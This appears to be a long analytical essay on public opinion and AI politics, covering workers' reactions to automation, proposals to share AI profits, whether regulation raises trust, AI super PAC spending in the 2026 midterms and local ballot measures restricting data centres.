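Jacobs' results suggest that pay and the other rewards of work both matter to workers' political attitudes. Workers who put pay first were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and the most inclined to support redistribution and to want to dismantle existing political institutions. But pessimism about politics and the sense that the system is rigged rose most steeply among workers who valued purpose, company or status when they expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry. These are correlations, as Jacobs acknowledges,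 but they give reason to doubt that cash alone would preserve trust in government, since some of the people who react most strongly to the threat care most about something other than pay.

### What threatened workers have done

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines in 1830. Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work. They also demanded higher wages, often in threatening letters signed by a mythical leader, "Captain Swing". The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines, and found that riots were much more likely there. To check that the machines were a cause, they also compared places with and without soil suited to wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. The machines provoked less unrest where labourers could find other work nearby.

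The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet many farmers gave up their machines, at least for some years, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. The riots may also have helped to extend the vote. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to more of the middle class, but not to the labourers.

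Like today's supporters of a robot tax, the rioters wanted to keep their work. They had few options besides rioting, because they had no vote, no effective union and only meagre poor relief. Modern workers have more ways to protest without destroying property, so the riots are better evidence of how much people will risk for their jobs than of how they will protest.

Workers exposed to industrial robots mostly responded through their votes rather than by demanding a share of the gains. In the 2016 American presidential election, Trump did better in areas where robots had spread more, according to a 2018 study by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not increased in the preceding years. Such an estimate is fragile when a few tens of thousands of votes decide a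 state, and it can't show that the people who changed sides were the ones robots had displaced.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) came closer to answering that question with data on individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated which occupations each voter would probably have had before robots arrived, and how easily robots could do that work. If they had used current jobs, a man who had lost factory work to a robot and now delivered parcels would have counted as unexposed. More exposed voters were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes such as hostility to immigrants.

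This seems to conflict with the surveys, in which people who fear for their jobs want robot taxes and a basic income. But voters can only choose from the parties on the ballot, and hardly any campaigned against robots. Borwein and colleagues argue that populist parties directed anger about automation at trade and immigration. They think AI may be different because it threatens more workers, including well-educated ones, and because politicians have since learned how much support they can win by opposing economic disruption.

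Guiso and colleagues (2022), whom Golin and Rauh cite, argue that financial crises did more than automation to increase populism, because automation produces winners as well as losers. Golin and Rauh reply that the winners hardly react. In their experiment, most of the political effects came from people who received bad news, while people who learned that their job was safer than they had thought changed their views much less. If voters respond to AI in the same way, a policy that left most people slightly better off and a minority much worse off could still lose support overall.

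### Can companies settle the terms in advance?

An AI company could try to prevent a backlash by promising the public a share of its future profits. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues that companies cannot settle the terms of sharing in advance.

One good reason to agree with him is that nobody knows whom the deal would have to compensate. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* shows that current models give widely different predictions of which occupations and sectors are vulnerable. A company that promised in 2026 to look after displaced programmers might find in 2030 that the angriest people were bookkeepers, or that the programmers wanted their jobs back rather than a dividend.

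A company may also abandon a promise to share its gains if it no longer has enough reason to keep it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit ended up with about a quarter of the shares. That stake may turn out to be very valuable, but OpenAI changed the terms before it had made the enormous profits it had promised to share.

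Voters could also demand more than the companies had agreed to give. Suppose every AI company handed over a tenth of its shares and AI then eliminated a third of all jobs. Politicians would be unlikely to defend that tenth as a final settlement to people who had lost their jobs. Many people would also say the companies never had the right to decide how much to share. Ruth might accept the dividend and still vote to tax what the companies kept.

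An early agreement to share AI profits can be useful even if it isn't final. If it sets a share of profits rather than a fixed sum, nobody has to forecast how large the profits will be. A tenth is $1 billion a year if the companies earn $10 billion, and $100 billion if they earn $1 trillion. A contract can also be harder to abandon than a promise. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", which would legally commit a company to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Shareholders might agree to this more readily now, while such profits are only a possibility, than once they are receiving them.

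Workers also have a reason to negotiate early. Jacobs found that the more likely people thought AI was to automate their job, the less income they would accept in exchange for giving up that job. The direction of causation is unclear, but if fear lowers people's demands, they will get better terms while their employers still need them. The bargaining-power argument predicts the same weakness for citizens as a whole.

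Alaska's oil fund gives a rough idea of how much an early agreement on sharing gains can achieve. In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a public fund, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The fund still exists, though Alaskans have argued about the size of the payment ever since.

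Hall therefore seems right that companies can't determine in advance what people will eventually receive, but if he means that nothing they do beforehand would last, that seems too strong. They could transfer shares to a public fund that they don't control, under a law that sets a minimum and leaves later governments free to ask for more. This would not give the companies the protection from future taxes that they presumably want most. There is also no evidence yet that owning a few shares would reconcile Ruth to an AI system that had taken her job.

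## Does regulation make people trust AI more?

Most Americans want more AI regulation, and a law can bind an AI company more firmly than its own promises. It is much less certain that regulation would make Americans trust AI more. Researchers have rarely tested this directly, and neither the European Union's AI Act nor the White House accord of September 2026 seems to have had a clear effect on trust.

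### Wanting rules without trusting the people who make them

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of the 1,330 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26 per cent said it had done about the right amount and 8 per cent said too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) said too little. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 per cent wanted the government to do more, although this group had only 84 people.

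*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. It found that 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80 per cent would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Only 69 per cent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Young adults are more worried about AI than older people in most recent polls, so greater worry evidently doesn't always come with greater demand for regulation.

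Demand for regulation looks weaker when people can easily say they don't know. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41 per cent thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 per cent thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. The question was about what the government would do, and it offered no "about right" option, which may explain why so many more people chose "too far" than chose "too much" in the Annenberg poll.

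Far fewer Americans trust the people who would write the rules. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. In a Fox News poll, 54 per cent said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government. Yet Quinnipiac University found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible, since people may want to hold a company responsible because they distrust it.

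Voters who trust neither party could still get AI rules from a body that neither party controls. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But "bipartisan" is an attractive word, and the figure doesn't show how many people would trust the agency once a president had appointed its members.

People in other countries often trust their own government more than Americans trust theirs. In the Ipsos survey, only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 per cent across 30 countries. When Pew asked in 2025 about regulating AI *effectively*, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government, 47 per cent did not, and 43 per cent trusted the EU. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, the median share who trusted the EU was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent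 for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

### Which rules do people prefer?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, two Swedish political scientists surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

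People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates their preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, so those choices revealed nothing about it. In the other 57 per cent, the gap must have been about 21 points:

0.12 / 0.57 ≈ 0.21

In other words, when people had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 60 per cent of the time.

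People preferred government to firms, and international to national rules, by only about 3 points each. The preference for government may be even weaker than that. It was 4.0 points larger when a topic came second in the questionnaire than when it came first, and 2.9 points larger when it came third. If the preference averaged 3 points across the three positions, it was only about 0.7 points for the first topic. Many people seem to have formed this preference while answering, as Zaller's theory would predict.

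| Country | Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Strong preference | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong preference | Government | International |
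| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker preference | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |

The two countries that lead in AI are the only ones where people don't prefer international rules, and an international agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without them. The averages in the second column are less informative because people in some countries tend to rate everything higher. Chinese participants, for example, rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did.

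The preference for safety over innovation also depends on what "innovation" means. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, cited by Stanford HAI, 58 per cent of respondents worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent thought it more important to protect industries through regulation. Someone could value medical advances over protecting industries and still put their own safety ahead of a technology company's next product.

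*Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody had to live under the rules they chose. The survey found that support for regulating AI was unrelated to trust in government, so a government apparently doesn't have to win people's trust before they will support regulation.

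### Does trust lead to support for rules, or the reverse?

Many studies examine how trust affects support for regulation rather than how regulation affects trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust in government, AI companies and AI itself predicts support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems.

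Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked for patterns across a whole questionnaire. They used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, to build a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help to predict each other, even after accounting for the other answers. Whether people had heard of the EU's plans depended mainly on their interest in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

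It is tempting to read the arrows as causes, but the same data usually fit an arrow pointing the other way. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people think the EU's rules are too weak, and 36 of those 40 want legal requirements for AI. Another 42 people want legal requirements without thinking the EU's rules too weak, which makes 78 in all. One can calculate the share who hold both views from either end:

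0.40 × (36/40) = 0.78 × (36/78) = 0.36

The first version starts with views of the EU's rules and the second with the wish for legal requirements. Both give the same answer, so these numbers can't show which view came first. With more variables, a network can sometimes rule out one direction, but only if the survey measured everything that influences both answers. Cremaschi and colleagues also fixed some directions in advance, for example by not allowing views on regulation to influence voting intention. The network shows which views go together, which is useful for deciding whom to talk to about a law, but it can't show that passing the law would change anyone's trust. The network also included no question about trust in institutions.

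### Do rules reassure people or alarm them?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that rules would reassure people. When he signed the White House AI accord, he wrote that it "should give people more confidence" that AI would work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Many people board a plane without worrying because they know an authority has certified it, and perhaps they would come to treat AI the same way.

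The opposite prediction is that regulation makes people trust AI less, because they take rules as a sign of danger. Someone who had never connected chatbots with biological weapons might learn from a new law that legislators take the connection seriously. The accord commits companies to monitor their models for biological and chemical threats and to make sure the models don't hack other systems.

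Both predictions could be true of the same person. She might decide AI is more dangerous than she had thought and also feel safer because somebody is now checking it. If researchers asked only whether she felt positive about AI, they would mix the two reactions, so they need to measure perceived danger separately from trust in the people managing it.

Each prediction has some experimental support. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that people trusted AI systems more, and were more willing to use them, if the systems carried a label showing that they had passed an independent audit. But when Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) told people about precautions against radiation from mobile phones and masts, the information tended to increase their sense of risk and did not increase their trust in the authorities.

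Perhaps the results differ because people take a label as a sign that a particular product has passed a test, and a precaution as a sign that nobody has ruled out a danger. If so, rules might reassure people more about a medical chatbot, which an auditor can test, than about superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could shut down a superintelligent system, so an honest auditor would have to refuse it the label.

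Wuttke and colleagues come closest to testing rules for government AI. In their experiment, trust fell when people read that citizens couldn't challenge an AI system's decisions. This doesn't show that a right of appeal would raise trust, because the experiment only told people about missing safeguards and never offered them a new one. People may take a right of appeal for granted, in which case losing it would anger them but having it confirmed would change little.

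### Europe since the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The law bans systems whose risks it treats as unacceptable, sets compulsory requirements for high-risk systems and encourages voluntary standards for minimal-risk ones (Zou, Zufall and colleagues, 2026, *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*).

Between 2022 and 2025, around the time the EU adopted its AI Act, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. It rose by 5 in Britain, which had left the EU and has no equivalent law. These figures are consistent with the Act having reassured people, but they don't show that it did. The share also rose by 9 points in China, ChatGPT was released during the period, and three European countries are too few to separate the effect of a law from the effects of other differences between them.

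The Act is also an unlikely cause because so few people know about it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a Forsa poll of 1,001 people, 68 per cent of whom had little or no confidence that German and European policy would limit AI's harmful effects. A law can't directly reassure people who have never heard of it, though it can still make them safer, and they may eventually trust AI more if fewer things go wrong.

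Trust in regulators also varies widely among countries with the same law. In the Ipsos survey of spring 2025, 33 per cent of Hungarians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 61 per cent of Poles. The ten EU countries in the survey averaged 48 per cent, below the worldwide average. Only the bans and a few other parts of the Act applied at that point, so this is an early test. Still, the differences suggest that people's answers depend mostly on what they think of their government in general.

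Europe's experience with genetically modified food is a longer test, and it gives little support to the idea that regulation reassures people. Support for the technology was slightly lower in 2010 than in 2005, even though the EU had widened and tightened its compulsory labelling rules in 2004.

### America since the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 allows a more recent, though imperfect, before-and-after comparison. The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026) describes that day's meeting as an attempt to reassure the public. ABC News and its partners ran their October poll about two weeks later.

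| Question | Before the accord | After the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government do too little to regulate AI? | 65% yes (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | About 67% yes (ABC News, October) |
| The same, among Republicans | 53% yes | 54% yes |
| Do you approve of Trump's handling of AI? | 31% yes (Labow, 24–28 September) | 30% yes (ABC News, October) |
| Which party do you trust on AI? | About half trust neither (ABC News, April) | 49% trust neither (ABC News, October) |

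None of these figures suggests that the accord reassured people. The Republican figure is the most informative, because Republicans are the most likely to believe Trump when he says that the companies will police themselves. The polls of his ratings were the closest together, only about two weeks apart. The margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.5 points, so his rating could have risen by two or three points without the polls showing it, but a much larger rise is unlikely.

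These comparisons are imperfect. Only the question about the parties came from the same pollster both times, and Annenberg asked about "the government" while ABC News asked about the federal government. The summer's AI incidents also fell between the first two polls in the table. If they increased demand for rules and the accord then reduced it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The accord was also a poor test of whether regulation reassures people, because it is voluntary. On the day Trump presented it, he again dismissed calls for more regulation, after weeks of calling fears about AI a hoax. People who heard both messages might reasonably have wondered why AI companies needed outside auditors if the fears were a hoax. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans want to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. The accord promised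 independent assessment but did not require it, so it left much of this demand unmet.

### What would a visible failure do?

If a law makes people trust AI more, failing to enforce it could undo that trust, perhaps faster than the law built it. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) asked students how imagined news about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. One of the few pieces of good news that mattered much was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. The students were only imagining these events, but their answers suggest that people want a regulator to be able to stop something, not just receive reports about it.

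The effect of a failure on public trust would probably depend on who discovered it. Suppose an AI company skips a compulsory safety test. If the regulator finds out within a week and suspends the product, people learn that the company broke the law, but also that somebody was checking. If a journalist finds out a year later, people learn that nobody was checking. The regulator's prompt action might still frighten people who had assumed that companies obeyed the law, so even successful enforcement could reduce trust in AI while increasing trust in the regulator.

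A failure needn't reduce demand for rules. In the seven-country survey, people who distrusted their government were no less keen on regulating AI, so a scandal could easily leave voters wanting more rules from institutions they trusted less. It might also change which rules they wanted. Most Americans prefer compulsory standards to a ban when they have to choose, probably because they assume the standards would work. If they stopped believing that, a ban could become more attractive, partly because people can check some bans for themselves. Ruth, the bookkeeper, can see whether a company has built a data centre at the end of her road, but not whether it has tested its model properly.

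An experiment could separate these effects. All participants would be told that a company had skipped a test. Randomly assigned groups would also be told that the regulator had caught this, that the regulator had missed it, or nothing about what the regulator did. Participants would then rate the danger of AI and their trust in the regulator, and choose between standards and a ban.

### Why demand for rules may fall after a law passes

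When a government regulates more, people may ask for less additional regulation simply because they have received some of what they wanted. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995) called this the thermostatic response, since a thermostat also stops calling for heat once a room is warm enough. In its simplest form:

demand for more regulation = preferred level − actual level

Suppose that Ruth wants regulation at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the actual level is 2, so her demand for more regulation is 6. Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 5, and her demand falls to 3. Her ideal level is still 8, though a lobbyist might claim that the public had lost interest in regulating AI. However, other events would produce the same fall in demand.

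| What happens | Preferred level | Level Ruth believes exists | Her demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| A law raises the level to 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| There is no law, but Ruth becomes less worried | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A voluntary promise changes nothing, but Ruth believes it | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last row is possible because people respond to the regulation they think they have. Most Germans had never heard of the AI Act, so they could hardly have responded to it. If Ruth learned from a scandal that nobody was enforcing the new law, her demand would return to 6, even if the text of the law hadn't changed. If the law had also alarmed her, her preferred level might have risen to 9, and her demand after it passed would have been 4 instead of 3.

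Wlezien found the thermostatic response in American views on defence spending, among other things. When spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further. He and Stuart Soroka later found similar patterns in Britain and Canada, mostly on issues that people cared about. Nobody knows yet whether opinion on AI regulation will follow this pattern. Regulation has no unit like the dollar, and Americans may struggle to keep track of how much there is when some rules come from states, some from Washington and some from the companies themselves.

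The usual poll question is also a crude measure of demand. Ruth would answer "too little" both before and after the law, although her demand had halved. The figures in the Annenberg and ABC News polls could therefore have stayed steady even if the amount of extra regulation people want had changed. In other cases, the question can exaggerate a change. Suppose 40 per cent of voters prefer level 8, 40 per cent prefer level 4 and 20 per cent prefer level 1. If regulation rose from level 2 to level 5, the share saying "too little" would fall from 80 to 40 per cent and a majority would say "too much", though nobody's ideal level had changed.

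Pollsters can tell these cases apart by also asking about a fixed policy, such as whether the law should require an independent safety test before a company releases a powerful model. If support for the test stays level after Congress requires it, while fewer people say the government does too little, the law has probably satisfied some of the demand. If support for the test falls too, people have probably changed their minds. The distinction matters most to anyone who wants to repeal the law because the public has stopped asking for regulation. If Ruth's ideal is still 8, repeal would return her demand to 6.

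## Does public opinion shape what governments do about AI?

Public opinion has affected AI policy most clearly where Americans could vote directly, in local ballots on data centres. It has had much less effect on Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law even though about two-thirds of Americans say the government does too little to regulate AI. Given research on other issues, a gap like this was predictable.

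### Do governments do what most people want?

The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. For 1,779 proposed changes to US national policy from 1981 to 2002, they compared what the government did with what three groups wanted: people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But among proposals that the affluent and the interest groups supported equally, support from middle-income people made almost no difference to what the government did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little independent influence on policy.

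Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) replied that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans took the same side on about 90 per cent of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so this is not strong evidence that the rich have an advantage.

This count leaves out how strongly each group felt, which Gilens and Page's method included. Both papers are compatible with the middle class mostly getting what it wants because richer people want it too.

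Gilens and Page also found that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. This result matters more for AI than the previous one, because majorities of both parties already want more regulation. Three things help to explain why such a large majority can fail to get the change it wants.

The first is low salience. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies across the American states and found that a state's policy matched the wishes of its majority only about half the time, and more often on issues that got a lot of attention. Legislators lose few votes by ignoring a weakly held opinion, and at the start of 2026 voters still ranked AI below most other issues.

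Veto points, the stages at which someone can stop a law, also protect the status quo. Suppose a popular AI bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing the House, a 50 per cent chance in the Senate and a 40 per cent chance of getting the president's signature. If these chances are independent, it has a 14 per cent chance of becoming law:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

Corporate lobbying widens the gap further because a company that opposes a bill needs to block it at only one of these stages. The company can also pay people to follow the bill's details for years, while most voters never hear about them.

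Officials' own views seem to be less of an obstacle, at least in local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, with the largest rise among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. The officials also favoured retraining (76 per cent) and rules to make AI systems safe and fair (72 per cent), but 58 per cent opposed a basic income.

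Fifty-seven per cent of the officials surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to do so. Three years later, data centres had put AI on the agenda of towns across the country. The survey doesn't cover members of Congress, who face far more lobbying than township trustees do.

### The rival super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC focused on AI, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. The group supports light regulation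 and a single national law that overrides state laws.

Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The strategy is to raise so much money that politicians fear becoming a target, which can influence even those the group never spends money against.

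The two networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he came second. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of everything the networks spent on primaries.

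His defeat is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. It is also weak evidence that the technology industry's money beat him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), describes him as buried by that money, but his own side's super PAC spent nearly twice as much. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

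The race nevertheless changed how the industry behaved. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the super PAC, and Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

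### Why win rates mislead

Judged by the number of its candidates who won, Leading the Future had the better election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

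But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which one party is almost certain to win. Suppose that it had backed 40 candidates with a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight with a 50 per cent chance. It could then have expected about 43 winners even if its money had not changed a single vote:

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

A network that backed five safe candidates and twelve in even races would have backed about 11 winners out of 17 on average. These mixes of races are invented, but the win totals they produce are close to both networks' real results, so the choice of races alone can produce win rates like these.

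*Election results*, a page on Molly White's tracker, shows that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent. But they spent only 72 per cent of their money on the winning side, because they lost some of their most expensive races.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also found that these super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. This is better evidence than an overall win rate, but it is more about cryptocurrency than AI. The largest loss by far was Ohio's Senate race, where the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million. Some of the AI money also came from groups that want more regulation.

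The competitive November race that drew the most AI money was for the South Carolina Senate seat, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Bloomberg reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Graham, and White puts AI spending at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. Politico attributes $4.8 million to two arms of Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future.

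None of them explains the difference. The lower figures may leave out the last days of spending or some of one arm's spending. Adding the figures together would probably count most of the same money more than once. The safest summary is that the network spent between $4 million and $5 million and lost.

Winning candidates may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the super PAC's funders oppose. Public First can expect more agreement from two of the winners it supported, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, because they wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado before winning seats in the House.

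### Did AI help to decide the midterms?

Several people close to the campaigns say it did. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign", and Representative Greg Casar described the results as an early tremor of a bigger AI earthquake. Public First and Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that wants stricter rules, made similar claims, which also help them raise money.

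The national swing is a good reason for doubt. Huber's *November Midterms Breakdown* reports that Democrats gained 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, and that 94 per cent of counties moved towards them compared with 2024. The average county moved 13 points. Such gains would not normally need a new issue to explain them when the president was from the other party and had an approval rating of 32 per cent.

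That swing is a rough benchmark for races in which Democrats campaigned on data centres. Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points in 2024. If the state had moved only as far as the average county, Sherrod Brown would have won his Senate race there even if his attacks on data centres gained him no votes. Trump won Texas by about 14 points, so Democrats needed a swing only slightly larger than average to win there.

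South Carolina is the strongest case for an effect, because Trump won it by 18 points and Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, and voters may simply have disliked Graham. The measure is also crude, because averaging across counties gives a county of a thousand ranchers as much weight as Los Angeles County.

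The reasons voters gave for their midterm choices point mainly to Trump. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 98 per cent of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate disapproved of his presidency. Sixty-two per cent of them called government corruption crucial to their vote, and 59 per cent the cost of living. Among all voters, only 23 per cent called data centres crucial. NPR's *6 takeaways from Democrats' big wave on election night* (2026) also treats the election as mainly a verdict on Trump.

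Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. If opposition to data centres had been enough to change votes, far more of those Republicans should have switched to Democrats.

AI could still have tipped a very close race, or contributed to the swing everywhere by making the whole Republican party look too friendly to billionaires. Comparing states can't detect an effect that was the same in all of them. But Democrats would very probably have won the House without AI as an issue.

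Politicians may still respond to AI as though it had decided the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear pro-AI money. If they do, public opinion will influence them even if they have misread the election.

### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in February and March, and again in June and July, whether they would support new data centres in their area. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent, strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent, and support fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Most people answered both surveys, and among those 1,241 people opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the change can't be due to a different sample. Opposition among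 Republicans rose from 39 to 54 per cent, at least as much as among Democrats.

In November, local voters acted on this opposition. Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters backed new limits in 40 of them. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 out of 47 for the year up to 4 November. The totals differ partly because some trackers cover the whole year and others a single day, and because they use different definitions of a data-centre measure. In every count, opponents of data centres had only one clear loss, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

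These votes are the closest thing to a direct link between public opinion and AI policy. In places with a ballot measure, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The national exit poll found almost the same level of opposition, 76 per cent, which suggests that campaigners had not chosen unusually hostile towns.

Veto points and money also mattered less than they do in Congress. Citizens started more than half of the measures themselves, without waiting for a council to act. Capital B reports an estimate, from a group that opposes data centres, that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The results would be striking even if the real advantage were much smaller.

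Some reports exaggerate what people voted for. No state held a vote on banning data centres, despite the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The article itself counts at least six localities that chose a ban. Many other measures apply only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts of power, or pause approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse the ban.

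The limits may also move data centres rather than reduce their number. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and a developer who loses in one town can try the next. According to National Law Review, sites with approval and power are becoming more valuable because competing sites are getting harder to build. Votes for limits could therefore help the companies that built first.

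### AI or electricity bills?

Most of these votes seem to have been about the data centres themselves and their costs. The common types of measure deal with power demand, size and local consent, and none sets rules for AI models. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

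Annenberg's surveys support this reading. While opposition to data centres rose by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise (it was 42 per cent in the first survey and 39 per cent in the second, a difference well within the margin of error). Growing fear of AI therefore can't easily explain the rise in opposition.

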